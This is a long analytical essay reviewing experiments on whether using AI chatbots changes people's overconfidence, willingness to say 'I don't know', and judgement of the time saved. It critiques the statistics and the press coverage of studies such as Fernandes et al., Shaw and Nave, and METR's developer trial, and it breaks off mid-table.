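In the paper, people without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it. Neither Aalto University's press release for the paper nor Dolan's article mentions this. The press release makes a causal claim in its title, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and Dolan wrote that AI assistance creates an "illusion of competence". In January a commentator for WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, asked how helpful AI can be "if it facilitates delusion about our own capabilities".

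The only support for the claim that AI makes people overestimate themselves more is a comparison in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment. The experiment had no unaided group, so they compared its participants, who overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems, with Jansen and colleagues' older unaided sample, who overestimated by about 1.4. By this comparison, AI appears to add about two problems to the overestimate.

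But the unaided group in the second experiment overestimated by 3.9 problems, although it scored almost the same as the older sample (9.7 against 9.5). Both groups worked without AI, yet their overestimates differed by 2.5 problems, more than the effect the first experiment seemed to find. It isn't clear why. Jansen and colleagues recruited elsewhere and offered no bonus for accurate estimates, and Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work in which such bonuses made people slightly more confident. The older sample is therefore a poor guide to what people in the first experiment would have estimated without AI.

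People working without AI don't consistently overestimate or underestimate themselves. In one experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which compared people's confidence with that of chatbots, 110 people working alone got 11.5 questions right on average and afterwards guessed 9.7. If a group using AI had done the same task and guessed its score perfectly, comparing its average error with zero would have shown no effect of AI. Yet that group would have been almost two questions more optimistic than the people working alone.

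Fernandes and colleagues do report all of this in the preprint. They note that the doubling of bias in the first experiment was "less pronounced" in the second, and that overestimation there was slightly larger without AI. But they also write in the abstract that the second experiment replicates the first, and in the discussion they treat overestimation as a downside of using AI. The second experiment did replicate the finding that people overestimate themselves with AI, but not the finding that they do so more than people working alone.

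### How far to trust the tie

The biggest weakness of the second experiment is that Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. This makes sense, since clicking through 20 problems alone is much faster than prompting ChatGPT 20 times. But it means the exclusions screened the two groups differently. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the preprint doesn't say that people were assigned to them at random.

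Excluding these people probably did not hide an AI effect as large as the one in the first experiment. For that, they would need to have *under*estimated themselves by a wide margin, which seems unlikely for people who had barely read the questions. If the excluded people in both groups had judged their scores perfectly, perhaps because they knew they had been guessing, including them would lower overestimation to 3.2 problems without AI and 3.7 with it, so AI would appear to add half a problem. If they had instead got about four right by luck and still claimed ten, the figures would be 4.3 without AI and 3.9 with it, and AI would appear to reduce overestimation slightly.

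The preprint's figures for the unaided score are also slightly inconsistent. It gives 9.50 for the unaided people who had taken the law school test before and 9.52 for those who hadn't, which can't average to 9.71. If the true figure is 9.52, the unaided group overestimated by 4.1 problems, which makes the comparison slightly more favourable to AI.

If AI had no effect on how people judge themselves, the group with AI should have overestimated itself less than the group without it, but the two tied. One reason to expect less overestimation is the hard-easy effect, the tendency for people to overestimate themselves less on easier tasks. Another is the limit on scores, which left people with AI room to overestimate by 6.7 problems on average, compared with 10.3 for people without it.

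Among people without AI, each extra right answer went with a self-estimate about 0.29 points higher, according to a calculation from the reported correlation. Extending that line to a score of 13.3 gives an estimate of about 14.7. People who scored 13.3 with ChatGPT's help estimated 17.1, so by this rough comparison, AI users' estimates were about two and a half points higher at the same score. Part of this difference is regression to the mean, but probably not all of it.

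Judging by this experiment, giving a firm's staff a chatbot like this one would not move their self-estimates further from the truth. Most of the public discussion has been about this effect, and has got it wrong. The popular claim is probably true in a different sense. If two people write equally good reports and only one used a chatbot, the chatbot user probably has the more inflated opinion of their own work.

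Unlike the self-estimates, the confidence sliders suggest that people were less overconfident with AI than without it. Weighting the ratings by how many answers were right or wrong gives an average confidence of about 85 with AI, when people got 67% right, and about 75 without AI, when they got 49% right. Read as probabilities, the ratings were 18 points too high with AI and 27 points too high without it. But people presumably guessed more often without AI, and guessing inflates overconfidence on a slider like this, so the self-estimates are better evidence.

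### Did AI remove the Dunning-Kruger pattern?

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used AI. They don't rest this on the usual plot of quarters, which they know can mislead. They fitted a Bayesian model in which each person has a skill θ, which produces both their score and their self-estimate:

score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

self-estimate ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ))

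Φ turns a skill into a chance of getting a problem right, so a θ of 0 means 50%. *b* is the group's bias, and a positive *b* means people in the group think they are better than they are. σ is a divisor, so a σ above 1 pulls everyone's self-estimate towards the middle of the scale. Weak performers then guess much too high, and strong performers only a little too high or even too low. The paper calls σ metacognitive noise, which is slightly misleading because σ doesn't make anyone's guess more random. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning-Kruger pattern only if *b* is above 0 and σ is above 1.

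The model treats a score as a combination of underlying skill and luck, so it partly accounts for regression to the mean.

In the first experiment σ was 1.01 with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.19, and 1.78 in the older sample without AI. In the second it was 1.13 with AI (0.93 to 1.36) and 1.53 without (1.18 to 1.96). The bias *b* in the second experiment was 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, too close to tell apart. The numbers are easier to grasp as predicted self-estimates. These follow from the model's middle values for the second experiment:

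| Expected score | Predicted self-estimate with AI | Predicted self-estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

The two columns are similar. With AI, low scorers guess slightly lower and high scorers slightly higher, as a smaller σ implies. At a score of 13.3, the model predicts a self-estimate of 16.5 with AI and 15.6 without. After accounting for luck, then, AI users are more optimistic than non-users with the same score by about one problem rather than two and a half.

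The table also shows that weak performers with AI still overestimate themselves more than strong ones. Even when σ is exactly 1, the same bias produces a smaller error near the top of the scale, because there is less room to overestimate. The raw results show the same pattern. In the first experiment, people overestimated by 4.5, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7 problems, going from the lowest of four score groups to the highest. The lowest group's error was more than twice the highest group's, although Dolan wrote that low and high performers "inflated their scores by similar amounts". People who scored 14, 15 and 16 gave average estimates between 17.4 and 17.7, so the higher scorers among them were more accurate mainly because their scores were closer to an estimate that hardly changed.

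The narrower spread of scores with AI could largely explain why the pattern faded in the comparison of quarters. In the second experiment, the standardised difference in overestimation between the bottom and top quarters was 1.42 without AI and 0.73 with it, about half, but the two quarters' scores were also closer together with AI. A fairer measure is how much overestimation falls with each extra right answer. Calculated from the reported correlations, it fell by 0.71 of a problem without AI and by 0.56 with it. That is a reduction of a fifth rather than a half, and the interval for the difference, roughly −0.06 to +0.37, includes zero.

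The model has its own problem with narrow spreads. It has no term for differences in optimism between people, so it treats wide variation in self-estimates as variation in skill. If AI narrows the spread of skill while self-estimates remain scattered, fitting the model requires a small σ to turn small differences in skill into large differences in self-estimates. A σ near 1 might then reflect bunched scores and differences in optimism, even if nobody judges their work any better. Refitting the model with a separate bias for each person would test this, and the data are public.

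Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have left people "equally skilled yet unaware". The correlation between score and self-estimate doesn't support the idea that AI decoupled the two. It was low in both cases, at 0.34 with AI and 0.25 without, but it should have been lower with AI if AI had weakened the link between how well people did and how well they thought they did.

### Are people who know more about AI more overconfident?

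After the overestimation itself, the most widely repeated finding was that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence," as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put it in the Aalto University press release. WBUR reported a version of this claim.

After the test, participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. Technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. The similar results make the link more credible, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate their score by about two thirds of a problem more than the average person. Critical appraisal had a weaker link, at 0.10 and 0.14, and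 practical use had hardly any.

The questionnaire also relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and people who say they understand machine learning well may also tend to give high estimates of their scores. Technical understanding was unrelated to actual scores in both experiments, so it is linked to overestimation only through higher self-estimates. The same pattern would appear if both answers reflected a generous view of oneself. People also rated their knowledge after the test, so those who felt it had gone well may have rated themselves more highly as a result.

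Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the unaided group, so their data can't show whether self-described AI experts also overestimate their scores when working alone. If they do so just as much, their knowledge of AI does not explain their overestimation.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found a similar link when people tried to tell AI-generated videos from real ones. Those who rated their AI literacy higher overestimated their scores and their standing relative to others by more, and they were more overconfident in their answers. They also performed better, but not by as much as they thought. So the link isn't limited to law school problems or to working with a chatbot. But this study also relied on people's ratings of their own AI literacy, and an objective test might give a different result. We can't yet conclude that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges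 of their work.

### Advice that people chose and advice they were given

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch, reports two experiments that together show how easily a study can produce a spurious effect of AI on self-knowledge. Participants planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each, they rated their confidence in planning it from 1 to 7. The advice was a plan that GPT-4 had written beforehand, the same for everyone, with some steps missing. Afterwards, GPT-4 counted how many steps of a model answer each participant's plan contained.

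In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. Among those who asked, people who were more confident beforehand wrote *less* complete plans. Among those who declined, more confident people wrote more complete plans, but this link was so weak that it could easily have been zero. The researchers concluded that the AI had disrupted calibration, their term for the link between confidence beforehand and the completeness of the plan.

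In the second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people, 146 to receive advice on two of the events and 154 to receive none, and the disruption disappeared. Advice did not clearly change the link between confidence and completeness, which the opening section mentioned from this experiment. That link was weak, at about three percentage points for each standard deviation of confidence. Advice did improve the plans, which covered 55.5% of the model answer with advice and 43.5% without it.

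Copying likely explains the discrepancy. When people could choose whether to ask GPT-4 for advice, over half of the plans from those who asked were near copies of its plan, and people with little confidence copied most closely. GPT-4's plan was long and detailed, so copying it earned a high score for completeness. Confident people changed more and scored lower. This produces a negative link between confidence and performance even if everyone accurately judges their own ability to plan a dinner party.

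The randomized experiment is therefore more credible, but it addresses a narrower question than Fernandes and colleagues did. People rated their confidence before they saw any advice, so the ratings reflect what they thought of their own planning, and nobody estimated how complete the finished plan was. The researchers asked for confidence again afterwards, but these later ratings had no clear connection with how complete the plan was after controlling for the earlier ones. Writing the plan, with or without AI, seems to have taught people little about its quality.

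The researchers also conclude that receiving advice raised people's self-confidence, but they base this on a more modest result. Average self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups, but for people who got advice, it depended less on their confidence beforehand. That could mean that hesitant people gained confidence, but it fits equally well with confident people losing some.

### An experiment in which AI did harm calibration

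In their conference paper *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) report the clearest contrary result. Participants made diagnostic decisions while an AI took over different amounts of the remembering and the judging. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without AI. Those who handed over only the judging became overconfident, while those who handed over both became underconfident.

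This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI doesn't affect self-assessment, but it doesn't support the popular claim either, since the people who got the most help were underconfident. Help with both parts may have made the decisions so much easier that accuracy rose faster than confidence, and the paper's title suggests something like this. The hard-easy effect would then be enough to explain their underconfidence. The overconfidence of people who handed over only the judging is more troubling, because help with a decision should, if anything, push people toward underconfidence.

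This result and that of Fernandes and colleagues could both be right, because the tasks differ enough. Law school problems put everything a person needs on the screen, so there is little to remember, and ChatGPT helps almost entirely with judgment. That seems to resemble the condition in which Cheatle and Banks found overconfidence, but they measured overconfidence relative to accuracy in a task where unaided people were fairly well calibrated. In the law school experiment, unaided people already overestimated their scores by four problems, so AI may have had little room to make them more overconfident.

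### A newer model, and numbers that don't add up

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared students who used a much more recent model, GPT-5.4, with students who didn't. Ren randomly assigned 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university to three groups and gave them 24 short problems in logic, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. Everyone first answered alone. One group then went straight to a final answer, another discussed the problem with ChatGPT first, and the third did the same but also answered questions designed to make them reflect.

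Ren stresses that ChatGPT raised students' final confidence, which was 76.1 out of 100 against 68.4 for those working alone. But accuracy was also higher with ChatGPT, at 72.4% against 65.8%, so overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) was 3.7 points with ChatGPT and 2.6 without. With groups of 114 and this much variation between students, a difference of about one point is too small to distinguish from chance. At first sight, this is a second randomised comparison, on other tasks and with a newer model, in which overconfidence was about the same with AI as without it.

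The figures in the paper can't all be right. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, the model's advice was wrong on about 34% of the problems. Students accepted 62% of that wrong advice, so they gave ChatGPT's wrong answer on about 21% of problems and rejected it on another 13%. Their final answer matched ChatGPT's on 59% of problems, so they matched a correct answer on about 38%. Even if they always found the right answer after rejecting wrong advice, their accuracy could be no higher than about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%. The reflection group's figures are inconsistent in the same way. Perhaps only one measure is wrong, but without knowing which, it would be unwise to rely on the comparison of confidence and accuracy.

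GPT-5.4 got a third of these short multiple-choice problems wrong, which is also a little odd, since models of that generation usually do much better on such questions. The result may therefore depend on something about the tasks or the answer key.

### After the AI has gone

*Designing Against Deskilling* asked learners to judge themselves on a final test after practising with or without AI. Learners in all groups tended to underestimate themselves, as the opening section described. Their sensitivity, measured by AUROC, averaged 0.75 for those who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had used an ordinary AI assistant, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. These averages leave out everyone who got all six test items right or all six wrong, which removed 64 of the 146 learners in the group without AI and 63 of the 137 in the group with the ordinary assistant.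 With only six items per learner, the individual values are also extremely rough, so the study could easily miss a real difference of 0.05.

The study found no reliable difference in underestimation, but that test covered all five groups. A separate calculation comparing only the learners without AI and those with the ordinary assistant alone gives a gap of 0.4 of an item, with an interval from just above 0 to about 0.8. Choosing one pair out of five groups after seeing the results can easily produce a false positive, so this is little more than a reason to repeat the comparison. If the gap held up, it would mean that practising with AI makes people rate themselves more generously and, in this case, more accurately.

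Few other studies address this question. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a systematic review of research from 2016 to 2026, covers 56 studies from after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of them measured how learners regulate their own thinking, usually by asking them to describe it. Only one study in the whole review measured how accurately learners judged themselves, and none tested whether learners who use generative AI still know what they can do without it.

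## What happens to confidence when the AI is wrong?

People usually stay confident when the AI is wrong. When researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI advice, most of those who saw it followed it. In an experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every answer, people were about as sure when the advice was wrong as when it was right. This is compatible with people overestimating their scores about equally with and without AI, as the previous section described, because an average over a whole test may not show what happens on the questions the AI gets wrong.

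### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write about such details online, so the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Some participants could ask it for advice, and others had no AI. Everyone could decline to answer by leaving the question blank or writing "I don't know".

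In one experiment, 812 people also answered "How confident are you about your answer?" after each question, on a scale from 0 to 100. About half had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
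| Wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Withheld | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

If the ratings are read as percentages, people without AI or stakes were overconfident by 2 points, and people with AI but no stakes by 66. (The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the groups with money at stake. Without stakes it rose to two and a half times the unaided level.)

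Two details of the scoring make the contrast look slightly larger than it was. The share of right answers is apparently out of all six questions, so a withheld answer lowers it as much as a wrong one. Among the answers people gave, about 33% were right without AI and 10% with it. People also rated their confidence after questions they had declined to answer, which probably lowered the average confidence without AI. But even if people without AI rated every withheld answer at zero, their average confidence in the answers they gave would have been only about 36, less than half the average with AI.

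People with AI seem to have contributed hardly any right answers of their own. In all but the first experiment, they saw a random one of three recorded AI answers to each question. Of these 18 answers, one (a green turtle) was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another (a white football kit with dark blue trim) partly matched an entry on it. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average. With no money at stake, people with AI scored between 7% and 10.5% across the experiments, while unaided people got more than a quarter right. Some people must have given up a right answer, or never looked for one, because the AI gave them a wrong one.

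Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following this advice can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That criticism would be fair if participants had known this, but they got no feedback and had no particular reason to think that this chatbot was bad at film questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, those models were often right, though all three got a question about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy wrong. It was therefore reasonable for participants to assume that the chatbot probably knew the answer, even though the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong. The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice they can't easily recognise, more than whether people are careless.

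### Saying "I don't know"

In every experiment, people with AI almost stopped withholding answers. With no money at stake, withholding fell from 36% to 6% when people could query the live model, and from 44% to 3% in a repeat with recorded AI answers. Unaided people withheld much less (17%) in the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate each answer encouraged people to guess. When they dropped the ratings in the next experiment, unaided withholding rose again to 32%, compared with 2% with AI.

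In these experiments, people chose whether to ask for advice, and when nothing was at stake they asked on more than five of the six questions on average. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do above search results. Withholding fell from 35% to 1%, and correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult an AI.

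Money made people more careful with the advice. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes at every question, they asked the AI about 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 10.5% to 16%. In the experiment with automatic advice it rose from 7% to 14%, so people must also have rejected more of the advice they saw. (One sentence in the paper says that money helped when AI was *un*available, but the figures show the opposite.)

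Money had much less effect on how often people withheld answers. With AI, the share of answers withheld rose from 2% to 8% in the experiment with reminders and from 1% to 7% in the one with automatic advice. People without AI who had the same money at stake withheld about 40%. Confidence with AI hardly changed either, falling from 75.9 to 73.5. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but none of the three experiments that tested this found that it did. Money raised withholding by at most about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it.

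Under these payment rules, anyone could avoid a loss by declining all six questions. Based on the shares of right and wrong answers, people would have lost an average of 3 to 7 cents without AI and 36 to 39 cents with it, so both groups answered too often.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for answering, so they respond when they would otherwise have felt too unsure. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and people's confidence rises above it. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering makes sense above 50% confidence, and people with AI gave average confidence ratings above 70. Unaided people with money at stake had an average confidence of only 38 and still answered 79% of the questions, so their threshold can't have been very high. Comparing how often people with and without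 AI withheld answers at the same level of confidence would help separate the two explanations. One experiment collected the ratings needed, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

### Puzzles on which the AI was secretly right or wrong

The film advice was nearly always wrong, so those experiments can't show whether people are less confident in wrong advice than in right advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the advice was right. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

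Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory, some with AI and some without. Those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. The figures with AI include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the AI, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. At the end, participants rated their overall confidence, which averaged 77.0 with AI and 65.3 without it. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not clearly less confident.

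Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. This was more common among people who trusted AI more, and less common among those who did well on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

But the 73% is a doubtful measure of how carefully people checked the AI's answers. It counts people as having surrendered if they read the AI's explanation carefully and were fooled by it, but not if they copied a right answer without thinking. The AI's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, so some people would have given it anyway. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy, from 45.8% for unaided people to 31.5% for people shown the AI's wrong answers. That is still a large effect, though smaller than the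 73% suggests.

Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second limit per puzzle in the second experiment. The limit made people less accurate but barely changed how often they followed wrong advice (72% with it, 75% without).

### Did incentives and feedback help?

In the third experiment, 450 people did puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone also did one randomly chosen puzzle without AI.

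| Share of right answers | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI gave right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI gave wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With incentives and feedback, people who consulted the AI rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without them. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they hadn't become more suspicious in general. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

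However, people with incentives and feedback may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they were working harder on every puzzle. The table shows that they also did much better without AI. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered performance by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with incentives and feedback. The difference between these drops could easily be chance, since each person did only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback made the drop smaller. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both.

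Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after every answer. The average was 82.2 on puzzles with AI available and 77.5 on the puzzle without it, and whether the advice was right or wrong made no detectable difference. People still had some idea of which answers were right. After accounting for whether the advice was right, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer.

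### When the model makes its own mistakes

Researchers can plant errors in any question, including ones that people would easily get right alone, whereas a real model's errors may be concentrated on questions that people also find hard. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied models' own errors. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items resembled the work of overseeing an AI, such as judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

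The researchers tested two forms of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and did not show which it favoured. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about.

| Accuracy | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
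| Possible answers from Sonnet, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Help barely changed overall accuracy, but people with help were right far less often on the items the model got wrong. On the items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. The items the models got wrong were also hard for unaided raters, who were right on only 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. Accuracy on the items the models got wrong had less room to fall than accuracy on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but it still fell by about 15 points with help.

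Offering alternatives didn't protect people much from Sonnet's mistakes. Sometimes Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception task, and 16% on a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they probably found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

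Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the unaided and assisted ratings in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. If the people with help were weaker raters, they should also have done worse on the items the model got right, but they did better on those. A harder problem is that "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when tested separately, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. On two of the eight sets of items, the separately tested model could search the web and the assistant couldn't.

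Raters stated their confidence on a five-point scale, but Shi and colleagues don't report how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The closest measure they report is agreement among the three raters, which had an AUROC of 0.64. The models' stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

They also tried a rule that used the rater's answer when the rater was more confident than the model, after adjusting both confidence levels for past accuracy. Raters helped by Gemini were more confident than unaided raters, so the rule used their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than those combined with unaided raters' answers, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

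Wrong advice doesn't always make people more confident. In one item, an AI trading agent told its manager about an insider tip but said it had not acted directly on the tip. The official label was "not deceptive". Three unaided raters agreed with the label, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw Sonnet's possible answers, and all called the message deceptive, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. The researchers picked this item as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But it shows that people can follow advice they doubt, and in those cases a low confidence rating would still be a reason to check the answer.

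### How a large error disappears in the average

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of the questions wrong. Then

average overconfidence = (1 − e) × overconfidence when the AI is right + e × overconfidence when the AI is wrong

Shaw and Nave's third experiment supplies the numbers. Average confidence with AI was about 82.2 whether the advice was right or wrong. Accuracy, combining the groups with and without incentives, was 74.4% with right advice and 37.7% with wrong advice. Reading the ratings as percentages, people were overconfident by 7.8 points when the AI was right and by 44.5 points when it was wrong. The AI was wrong about half of the time, so the average was

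0.5 × 7.8 + 0.5 × 44.5 ≈ 26 points

On the puzzle without AI, people had an average confidence of 77.5 and an accuracy of 52.7%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With an AI that was wrong half the time, average overconfidence was nearly the same, because correct advice reduced it about as much as wrong advice increased it.

If people responded in the same way to a more reliable AI, the average would look better and better:

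| Share of questions the AI gets wrong | Average overconfidence with AI | Overconfidence on the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 points | 44.5 points |
| 20% | 15 points | 44.5 points |
| 5% | 10 points | 44.5 points |
| 1% | 8 points | 44.5 points |

If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, people using it would overestimate their performance by 10 points, compared with 25 for people working alone, so they would seem much better calibrated. But they would be just as overconfident as before on the questions where the AI misled them.

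People would probably respond somewhat differently to a more reliable AI. They might trust it more and check it less, which would make them more overconfident on the questions it still gets wrong. Their confidence might also rise on the questions it gets right, so the averages in the table are only illustrations.

Shi and colleagues' accuracy figures follow the same arithmetic. Sonnet got 34.7% of the items wrong. On those, its help lowered accuracy by 16.1 points, and on the rest it raised accuracy by 7.3:

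0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ −0.8 points

This matches the small overall fall from 62.5% to 61.7%.

The equal overestimates on the law school test could hide a similar pattern. ChatGPT alone got nearly a third of those problems wrong, so people who used it may have been less overconfident than unaided people on the problems it got right and more overconfident on the ones it got wrong. Splitting users' confidence ratings by whether ChatGPT had given them the right answer would test this.

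An employer therefore can't use the experiments with wrong advice to judge how well calibrated its staff are when they use a good chatbot. The 66 points of overconfidence on the film questions show only what can happen when the AI is wrong. If an analyst's chatbot gets 2% of its figures wrong, being overconfident by 66 points on those figures adds only 1.3 points to the analyst's average overconfidence. The average would look fine even though the analyst was still sure of the few figures that most needed checking.

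Whether it is bad for people to stop saying "I don't know" also depends on how often the AI is right, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, someone who copies an AI that is right 95% of the time averages 0.9 points per question, while someone who withholds every answer earns nothing. Copying every answer would stop being worthwhile only if a wrong answer lost at least 19 times as many points as a right one earned. A mistake about a drug dose may well be that serious, but a mistake about the colour of a cartoon turtle is not.

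## Do people know how much time and quality AI gained them?

People often overestimate how much time AI saves them, partly because they rarely find out how long the same work would have taken without it. The best-known evidence comes from early 2025, when experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. AI tools are much better now and probably do save programmers time, but nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly how much. There is less evidence about whether people can judge how AI affects the quality of their work.

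### The developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

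Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They worked much as they normally would and recorded how long each task took. In total, they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging about two hours per task.

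The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how long developers had expected each task to take. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer. The table shows what this means for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, and what people believed.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the task | 76 |
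| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. Becker and colleagues found that the developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

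The developers reported the time they spent on each task themselves, yet they still wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. This is understandable, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Each developer completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths, roughly half of them with AI. Across all 246 tasks, the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. With only one developer's tasks, about a sixteenth of that data, the interval would be roughly four times as wide, from about a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. Developers could hardly have told from their own experience whether AI was helping, and their estimate of the time saved barely moved, from 24% before the tasks to 20% after the study.

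The slowdown itself suggests that developers misjudged AI. They didn't have to use it when it was allowed, so if they had judged it accurately and cared only about speed, they would have avoided it whenever it was going to slow them down. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism among five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI. But some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been willing to work more slowly for that reason. Others said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, though it slowed them about as much as it slowed the rest.

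In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and may remember the ones that worked but forget the time they spent on the rest.

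The trial was small, and its participants knew their code unusually well, so AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better systems could save time even for developers like these.

### What later studies found

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Negative numbers mean tasks took less time with AI.

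| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
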